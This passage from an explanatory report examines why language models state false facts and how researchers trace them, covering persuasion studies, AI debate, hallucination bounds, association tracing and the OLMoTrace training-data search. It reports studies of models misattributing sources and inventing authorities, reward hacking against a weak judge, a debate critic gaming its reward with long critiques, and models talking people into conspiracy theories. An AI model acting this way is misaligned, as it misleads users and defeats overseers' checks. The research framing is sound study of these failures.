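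In these experiments, whether a falsehood survived counterargument depended on how it had entered the model and how plausible it was. Arguing against a claim may therefore reveal more about its origin than about its truth. A guessed birthday, which no training documents support, might well be easier to dislodge than a planted fact, but neither experiment tested ordinary confabulations.

### Pressing a human judge

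*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people, like models, can be argued out of the truth. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed about 91% of the theories as false, so the models arguing against them were usually correct.

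| Model | Average change after arguing for the theory | Average change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. When the model had no safeguards, participants who heard it argue for a theory gave its arguments higher ratings for strength than participants who heard it argue against one.

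The averages don't show a difference in how often people changed their minds by a large amount. In the experiment with safeguards removed, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Truth may therefore have some advantage in producing large changes of mind, though Costello and colleagues found this pattern only when they examined the distribution afterwards.

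Requiring accuracy made a larger difference, cutting the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds and leaving the effect of arguing against one about the same. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory once it began setting out accurate facts. Even when it complied, it was less persuasive than without the requirement. GPT-5.2 also argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was supposed to support it, without any instruction to be accurate, and belief fell by 14 points.

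Accuracy is only a partial safeguard, because a speaker can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context. When GPT-4o promoted a theory, the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

The damage was reversible. After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false statements, and belief dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. Participants also learned then that the first conversation had misled them, so the corrections may not account for the whole drop. Everyone in these experiments began undecided, and firm believers might respond differently. But for undecided people, a change of mind is poor evidence about a claim unless something ensures that the persuader is honest.

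### Debate between models

One remedy for a misleading speaker is to let the judge hear an opponent. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this for AI in 2018. In their scheme, called debate, two equally capable models defend different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. They hoped the model defending the truth would point to a specific flaw in the other's case, so that the judge would have to check only that flaw, which may be much easier than working out the answer. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", where a single model argues for an answer.

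In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debate between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Work led by Zachary Kenton the same year found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge had all the information. This suggests that part of the benefit in the first study came from debaters passing on evidence rather than from arguing against each other. The comparison between debate and consultancy, in which a lone adviser argues for one answer, was also somewhat unfair. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the experiments in which debate did better gave the adviser the wrong answer to defend half the time.

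*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that handicap by letting one model choose its own answer and a critic agree or disagree with it. The tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. Across five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three and made no difference in two. The verdicts improved mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. This happened only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's points instead of taking them on trust. Elasky and colleagues present these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Nearly all the improvement came from a single independent criticism, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing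 measurable.

Human judges can benefit too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate, and choose again. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could have been chance.

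Developers can also use debate during training, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. But in early trials without a length limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing long criticisms, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to 150 words or fewer.

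A debate about Varnholt's birthday would help if a critic could point the judge to the baptism entry, but arguing won't produce a record of his birth if neither debater has one.

### When a flawed argument costs too much to refute

A debater who knows that a conclusion is false may still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report running into this problem in debates between people about physics questions. They call it the obfuscated argument problem.

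Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be extremely hard to factor. An honest debater correctly says that it has smaller prime factors, citing a reliable mathematical test that detects such numbers without finding the factors. A dishonest debater denies this, picks some number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of those statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where the factors lie, which the test doesn't reveal. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere.

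Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. They worried more about the physics debates, where a dishonest debater could choose a series of claims, each building on the last, that sounded reasonable and had perhaps an even chance of being true. Once the series was long enough, some of the claims were false, but neither side knew which.

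A long argument gives a dishonest debater an advantage because a single false step is hard to find. If an argument has 10,000 steps and exactly one is false, a judge who checks 100 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Those chances add up over many steps, even though the objection sounds weak. If each of the 10,000 steps independently has a 0.01% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. A sound argument of the same length would look almost identical to the judge, since nearly every step the judge checked in either argument would be correct.

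In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed debate rules to deal with this. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each smaller claim a probability. The prover must then choose one of those probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, so the prover, rather than the estimator, has to locate a specific error. If the prover has hidden a mistake so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can assign low probabilities throughout, and the prover will have trouble showing that any of them is unreasonable.

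However, these rules also reject some correct arguments. If tiny changes in the probabilities of an argument's parts would overturn its conclusion, the prover can lose even when every part is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their result for arguments without this fragility. Their original proof contained an error, which a version dated July 2026 corrects with a new definition of stability. The theorem is about idealised debaters and leaves open how well a trained model would play by these rules.

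This problem is unlikely to affect a short claim about a birthday, but a long technical report could easily contain such an argument. A critic's failure to refute the argument is then evidence for it only if the critic would probably have found any flaw it had.

### Asking the model where it learned something

A user who doubts Varnholt's birthday can also ask the model where it got the date. The answer is another output of the same model and may be a confabulation too, so investigators cannot rely on it to trace the date's origin.

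Models can identify the source of a claim accurately when it is in the prompt. When the original version of Sutradhar and Roger's model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. After further training, the model presented the same kind of fact as its own knowledge, invented authorities to support it, and in one case dismissed the true account as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded it for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, and it named its real source even less often. Their results show that training can change the source a model reports while the real source stays the same, but not how common this is in ordinary models, because they set out to produce the behaviour.

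Questions about training itself are harder. In another experiment in *Believe It or Not*, researchers told models that they had recently learned some false information and asked what it was. Models sometimes named the implanted topic, but this was weak evidence of self-knowledge because they named it about as often when told that the information was true. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the topic had become prominent in the model, so it came up whether the question implied it was true or false. When they mixed ordinary web pages into the training and taught the model to bring the fact up mainly after a special marker, the model almost entirely lost the ability to name the topic, though it still held the false belief about as firmly as before.

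A model may be unable to name a source for a claim it learned from thousands of documents, or it may invent a source. Its answer is still useful if it is specific enough to check. If the model names a real biographical dictionary, the critic can look up Varnholt's entry, which is evidence about him even if the model never saw it in training.

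## How training produces false claims

A model's account of where it learned something is unreliable, so an investigator who wants to know why a model gave 14 March 1821 as Elias Varnholt's birth date has to examine its training. Research on confabulation points to five main kinds of origin for false claims.

| Training origin | How it could lead to the wrong birthday | Does a document state the false claim? |
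|---|---|---|
| A copied falsehood | A local-history website misprinted the date | Yes |
| A gap filled by a plausible guess | No document gives Varnholt's birthday | No |
| A frequent association that outweighs the correct one | Many documents link the date to his better-known brother | No |
| A mistaken sense of knowing the subject | Many documents discuss his bridges, so his name is familiar to the model | No |
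| A reward for answering | Training scored "I don't know" no better than a wrong date | No |

A false claim has to appear in the training data only if the model copied it. In the other cases, an investigator who searches the data for the date next to Varnholt's name may find nothing, or only accurate documents, such as correct ones about his brother.

A false claim often has more than one of these origins, each explaining a different part of it. A gap explains why the model had no correct date to give. An association may explain why it gave 14 March rather than another day, and a reward may explain why it gave a date at all. An investigator who finds one origin should therefore check for the others.

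### Gaps and plausible guesses

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and a good prediction can be a false statement. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful even though it has no information about her lunch. But if a model writes such sentences using the same probabilities, almost all of them will be false.

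Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model has to write some falsehoods even if its training data contain none. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, one can group all possible statements by how likely the model is to write each one. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as of real text.

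For a model trained on n documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{false-statement rate} \;\geq\; \frac{S}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

- The false-statement rate is the probability that a statement is false when the model writes it without a prompt.
- S is the number of singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data.
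- Miscalibration is 0 for a calibrated model and can rise to 1. It is roughly the share of the model's probability that one would have to move to make the model calibrated.
- F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones. For something like lunches, H is so much larger that this term is tiny.
- The last term allows for chance in which documents ended up in the training data, and it shrinks as n grows.

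The share of singletons, statements that appear only once in the training data, indicates how much the data leave out. A statement removed at random will be absent from the remaining data only if it was a singleton, so the share of singletons estimates how often the next statement from the same source would be new. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If the share is 20%, a calibrated model has to assign about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

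The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, every document is true, and the documents are independent draws from a source that never changes. It also assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that all the statements missing from the data are about equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala can relax this last assumption somewhat, but it rules out facts that follow a pattern. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can infer what they will eat next Tuesday. Varnholt's birthday would also be less arbitrary if the corpus contained his baptism record, since babies were usually baptised soon after birth. Errors in the training data, however, would probably raise the model's error rate above the bound.

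The bound does not explain why a model would invent facts that appear many times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala argue that few references should be singletons, because most published papers appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' CVs. Models have nevertheless been notorious for inventing references, so there must be another cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since the model's parameters have to store a great deal besides titles.

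### Extending the bound to other errors

Kalai and colleagues generalised this result in 2025 by comparing writing with an apparently easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues proved that

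$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, err_iiv is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is It Valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold, as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

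The inequality follows from the two ways of failing the test. If the model accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, it gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what it writes. If the model rejects true statements, it gives them less probability than they have in real text. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must go to other rejected statements, and nearly all of those are false.

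Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gives too little probability to the statements it accepts, multiplying those probabilities by a number slightly above 1 and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 would reduce the loss. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce loss, so a well-trained base model should have little of this error left. Consistent with this account, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

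The 2025 result covers errors unrelated to missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Searching the training data for a false document about the spelling of "DEEPSEEK" would not explain the error.

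Neither result makes confabulation inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never confabulate. But it would be badly calibrated, because real text contains many statements it would never produce.

### An example with birthdays

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 2,000 give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the data, and the other 8,000 repeat the birthdays of better-known people. The singleton rate is 2,000 divided by 10,000, so a calibrated base model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong, minus some corrections.

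For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues give a version of the bound that allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the first correction is only about half a percentage point. The second depends heavily on the amount of data:

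| Birthday statements | Singleton rate | Correction for wrong answers | Correction for sampling | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.5 points | 90 points | no guarantee |
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 20% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

With 10,000 statements, 20% is therefore a reasonable expectation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. With a billion, the theorem guarantees a minimum close to 20%. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that produces a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so the minimum for all calibrated models can't be much higher than that.

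The 20% is a share of answers, not of people, and it assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training data mention them. The errors come from people whose birthdays are missing from the data. The number of singletons only indicates how often such people will come up, and the model could memorise all 2,000 singletons. If Varnholt's birthday appeared once in the corpus, the bound would not show that the model's answer about him was a guess.

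### Testing the link with singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first used a simple model that chooses each item in a list based only on the item before it. They trained it on 10,000 lists, each giving a film's title, two actors, director, genre and year. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the model's lists that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a false-statement rate below the singleton share is consistent with the bound.

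They then trained four small language models further on invented biographies, and again found fewer false statements when the data contained fewer singletons. In one experiment, they deliberately made T5-Small miscalibrated by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of training. The rate of false statements fell by about 40%, although the share of singletons stayed at 28%.

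The method's effect depended on timing. Repeating examples at the end of training made two GPT-2 models write more falsehoods, while repeating them at the start reduced falsehoods by 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages did not help any of the models.

The improvement may also be of little help to someone asking about Varnholt. Miao and Kearns measured falsehoods in biographies that the model wrote without being asked a question. They think the repetition worked by making the model favour facts it had learned well. A model can stick to such facts when it writes freely, but not when it is asked directly about Varnholt. When they prompted T5-Small for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same after the repetition began, whereas it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

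If miscalibration can reduce the number of falsehoods, a developer might hope to eliminate them by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework this is not enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. If U is the number of possible statements missing from the data and K is the largest number of statements that could be true, then with a probability of at least 1 − d,

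$$\text{false-statement rate} \;\geq\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{d\,U}\right)$$

If missing statements outnumber true ones by a thousand to one and 30% of what a model writes is new, setting d to 0.01 gives 99% confidence that at least 27% of its output is false. The formula doesn't include calibration. If the model spreads its probability over many new statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking the true ones.

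This result depends on a strange definition of truth, in which a statement is true if the source of the training data could have produced it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as false. This is harmless for birthdays that nobody could work out, but a serious problem when a model draws a correct conclusion from two facts it has learned.

Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews. They asked human and AI judges whether each new text could be a review. The share that failed this test closely followed the innovation rate, but the test did not measure whether the texts were true.

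### Why grading rewards guessing

A base model that guesses could still learn in post-training to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual tests give no credit for it. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, a model that is 10% confident in a date averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by declining, so guessing scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

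If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3, which is a loss of 2.6 points on average. The model should then decline. Kalai and colleagues choose the penalty by working backwards from the confidence a model should have before it answers. If its chance of being right is p and an error costs c points, its average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

Declining scores 0. For answering to become worthwhile exactly when p passes a threshold t, the average score has to be 0 at p = t. Solving t − (1 − t)c = 0 gives

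$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% calls for a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% calls for 9. The 3-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions a fair answer containing a confabulation may still score higher than an admission of ignorance.

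They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main tests instead of creating more hallucination tests, which developers can ignore. They also want each question to include its confidence threshold. A model could then do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence was above it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers less often will do better on some tests and one that answers more often will do better on others, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair.

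The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much confabulation the tests cause. A test affects a model only through its developers, who choose training data and rewards partly to improve the model's scores. Kalai and colleagues examined how tests grade answers, but they did not retrain a model under a different grading scheme to see how much less it would confabulate. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search fails, guessing still scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

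### Frequent associations

A model can give a wrong answer even when its training data contain everything it needs for the right one, because the wrong answer is more strongly associated with the words of the question. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. Asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, a model may answer "Einstein", because so many documents mention Einstein and special relativity together. They also describe a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, as people normally would for such a short distance, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

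When Hu and colleagues gave recent models 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. On 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning settings. These results don't directly show that word frequencies in the training data caused the errors, because they are evidence about how models behave.

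*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to find the words in a prompt that trigger a particular false answer. In one example, the prompt describes a successful singer born in New York and ends with "He is El". A correct continuation would be Elvis Crespo, but the model Olmo-7B may write "Elton John", the name of a singer born in England. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. Elton John wrote songs for that film, so documents often mention them together, and the word "never" does little to weaken the connection.

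Sun and colleagues call a set of tokens a subsequence if the tokens appear in the same order in the prompt, with or without other tokens between them. They measure the association between a subsequence s and a false phrase o as

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \text{ appears in the output} \mid s \text{ appears in the prompt})}{P(o \text{ appears in the output})}$$

If "Elton John" appears in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of outputs when the prompt contains certain tokens, Ψ is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A value of 0 means that the tokens make no difference. If the subsequences act independently, one can add their values, and the model is likely to give the false answer when that answer's total exceeds the correct answer's total.

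The measure can help distinguish two origins of false claims. A strong association with the false answer suggests that a frequent connection outweighed the correct one. If neither answer has a strong association, the model probably had little relevant information and its choice depended on random sampling. A corpus that contained no birthday for Varnholt would probably produce the second pattern.

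Training also favors frequent associations. Sun and colleagues show that, in a simplified language model, the size of the adjustment to an association depends on how often its trigger occurs in the data and how far the model's predictions are from the data. A rare trigger causes little adjustment even when the model's predictions are badly wrong, so a correct but rare association may remain weak.

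Calculating Ψ exactly would mean trying every possible prompt, so the tracing algorithm takes a sample:

1. It makes 512 variations of the original prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, such as "born" with "died" or "Raymond" with "Robert".
2. It runs the model on the variations and records which outputs contain the false phrase.
3. It calculates Ψ for each single token in the prompt and keeps the 20 highest-scoring tokens.
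4. It adds one more token to each of these, calculates Ψ again and keeps the best 20 combinations. It repeats this step until the combinations reach the maximum length or stop improving.

To check the results, Sun and colleagues kept only the tokens the algorithm had selected, which made up half the prompt, and replaced the rest in four different ways, including with random tokens. If the selected tokens triggered the false phrase, it should still appear. It appeared 46.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the best of the standard methods that finished in time. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

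In one case, researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise a paper but gave it only the web address. The model instead described a much more famous paper, which introduced the Adam training method. The algorithm identified fragments of the address as the trigger. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when a similar address followed a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

These tests identify triggers in the prompt but not origins in the training data. To connect the two, Sun and colleagues used Olmo-7B, whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the false phrase. They compared this share with how often the trigger reproduced the false phrase in the model's output. The correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

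That is good evidence that the associations come from the corpus, but the phrase could occur anywhere after the trigger in a document of up to 4,096 tokens, so the matching text may not state how the two are related. An article that correctly credits Elton John with songs for *The Lion King* would count as a match, although it doesn't say he was born in New York. The correlation also cannot show that removing those articles would change the model's answer.

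### A mistaken sense of knowing a subject

Many assistants decline some questions about people they don't recognise, so an investigator may want to know why a model didn't decline this one. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the answer inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers can often work out what an individual pattern responds to.

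The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, one pattern was active almost only for known subjects and another almost only for unknown ones. For example, the "known" pattern was active for Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" pattern was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and an invented song, "Turquoise Submarine".

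Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these patterns while asking the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model decline almost every question. Removing that pattern from the model's parameters made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model confabulate. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the "known" pattern was strengthened. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

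*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) identified a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model declines to answer by default, but features that respond to a known subject switch this default off. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model can confabulate when it recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. If Varnholt's name appears in many lists of bridges, the model might recognise it and stop declining, even though it never learned his birthday.

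A model can detect that a subject is unknown and still answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separated invented subjects from real ones. Moving the activation along this direction made refusal words less likely and fabrication more likely. Asked for the capital of Norlandia, an invented country, the model was about 99% likely to begin by repeating part of the country's name. The part of the activation outside the detecting direction came mostly from this copying and was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it. A signal that researchers can use to identify unknown subjects may therefore have little effect on the answer, or even make fabrication more likely.

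These mechanisms are more immediate causes of a false claim than its training origin. Training sets the model's parameters, the parameters and the prompt together produce the internal signals, and the signals help produce the answer. An investigator who finds the "known" signal active for Varnholt has learned something about the last part of this chain, but several kinds of training could have led to it. The signal might be active because the model was trained on text about his bridges, or because he shares a surname with a famous person. It could also be active if the model had copied the date from a misprinted web page, since its training data would then have included text about him too.

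In the Wilson Brown experiment, Ferrando and colleagues produced a confabulation by changing an internal signal while the model was running, without altering any training document, example answer or reward. The same kind of signal can therefore have different causes, so finding it does not show which cause produced it.

They found the patterns in the base model, yet the same patterns affected how often the chat model declined to answer. Apparently, pretraining taught the model to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, and post-training connected that distinction to refusal. If a model recognises Varnholt's name and invents his birthday, the fault could lie in either stage.

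## Searching training data for the words of a claim

An investigator who suspects that a model copied Elias Varnholt's birthday from a document can search the training data for it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system that searches a model's full training data while the user waits. The system finds stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in the data and shows the documents that contain them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the Olmo models, built OLMoTrace.

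### How the search works

OLMoTrace runs on infini-gram, a search engine built around a sorted index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. The text "the cat saw the cow" has five suffixes, which in alphabetical order are:

1. cat saw the cow
2. cow
3. saw the cow
4. the cat saw the cow
5. the cow

Sorting puts suffixes that begin alike next to each other, so both occurrences of "the" are at the bottom of the list. A computer can find them by comparing "the" with the middle entry, discarding the half of the list that can't contain it, and repeating the process on the remaining half. About 40 such steps are enough for a list of several hundred billion entries.

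Suppose a user asks when the bridge engineer Elias Varnholt was born, and the model replies, "Elias Varnholt was born on 14 March 1821 and is best known for his bridges." The response has 16 tokens if each word, number and full stop counts as one. Suppose only four training documents share any wording with the response. A family history and a ship's passenger list both contain "Karl Varnholt was born on 14 March 1821", a bridge catalogue contains "Elias Varnholt was the engineer", and a web page describes a poet who "is best known for his sonnets". OLMoTrace then works in five steps.

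1. It finds the longest matching spans. From "Elias", the longest run of words that appears in the data is "Elias Varnholt was". From "Varnholt", it is "Varnholt was born on 14 March 1821". The runs that start at "was" or "born" end at the same place, so they are only parts of that span and the program drops them. The remaining match is "is best known for his". A span can't start or stop in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or line break.
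2. It keeps the rarest spans. The program multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data and keeps the spans with the smallest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, rounded up, which here means one span.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span it kept, choosing ten at random if there are more. Here it retrieves the family history and the passenger list.
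4. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and passages from the same document into one entry. This example has nothing to merge.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores each document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's question and the model's response together. If the family history also mentions Elias and his bridges, it ranks above the passenger list.

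As an example of the choice in the second step, suppose "was", "on", "is", "for" and "his" each make up 1 in 100 tokens, and "born", "14", "March", "best" and "known" each make up 1 in 10,000. "Elias" and "1821" each make up 1 in a million, and "Varnholt" makes up 1 in a billion.

| Span | Length | Product of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Varnholt was born on 14 March 1821 | 7 tokens | 10⁻³¹ |
| Elias Varnholt was | 3 tokens | 10⁻¹⁷ |
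| is best known for his | 5 tokens | 10⁻¹⁴ |

The stock phrase comes last even though it is longer than "Elias Varnholt was". An earlier version of OLMoTrace kept the longest spans instead and found less relevant documents.

The user now sees the birthday highlighted, with a family history at the top of the list. Someone who looks only at the highlight may think that the training data confirm the date. The whole sentence in the family history shows that the birthday is Karl's, so a user who reads it may suspect that the model mixed up the two men. The bridge catalogue doesn't appear, because the second step discarded its span and BM25 only reorders documents already retrieved.

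### Scale, speed and relevance

For the model OLMo 2 32B, OLMoTrace searches about 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. These documents cover every stage of training, although post-training data make up only 1.6 billion of the tokens.

Liu and colleagues timed the system on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of the models. The responses averaged 458 tokens, and the searches averaged 4.46 seconds. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), by OLMoTrace's lead author, estimates that looking up every possible span separately would take about 20 minutes.

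The program saves time by doing one main lookup for each position in the response. It searches the sorted list for all the text from that position to the end of the response. That full text is almost never in the training data, but one of the two entries next to where it would belong shares the longest possible opening with it. The program can therefore find the longest match without trying each length in turn, and it can process all the positions at once.

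Liu and colleagues also measured how relevant the documents were, on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). With early settings, a human expert gave the first document an average of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43. GPT-4o's averages for the same documents were 1.73 and 1.28. The researchers then used GPT-4o's scores to tune the system, and its final averages were 1.82 and 1.50. GPT-4o gave 63% of the first documents a 2 or 3. No human rated the final version, and the researchers tuned the system on the same measure they report, so these last figures may be slightly too high.

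The scale measures only whether a document is on the right topic. A biography of Varnholt that gave a different birthday would score 3.

### Which models it supports

Ai2's *Going beyond open data* announced OLMoTrace on 9 April 2025 for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. Ai2 extended it to Olmo 3 in November 2025, and Willison's *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025) describes using it with the 32-billion-parameter Think model on Ai2's public chat site, the Playground. Ai2 added Olmo 3.1 to the Playground a month later. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (July 2026) describes OLMoTrace as working with its "fully open Olmo models" but doesn't list versions.

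Researchers who want to write their own searches have fewer models to choose from, because the public indexes listed in infini-gram's *API Endpoint* cover the exact training data of the three original models but not of Olmo 3.

The method would work for any model, but it requires access to the training data. For most commercial models, outsiders can search only public text that the developers may have used. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes a compressed version of infini-gram that covers 83 terabytes of text, including seven months of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of most models' pretraining data. A match there shows that a page was available to the developers, but not that they trained on it.

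### A wrong date for the end of training

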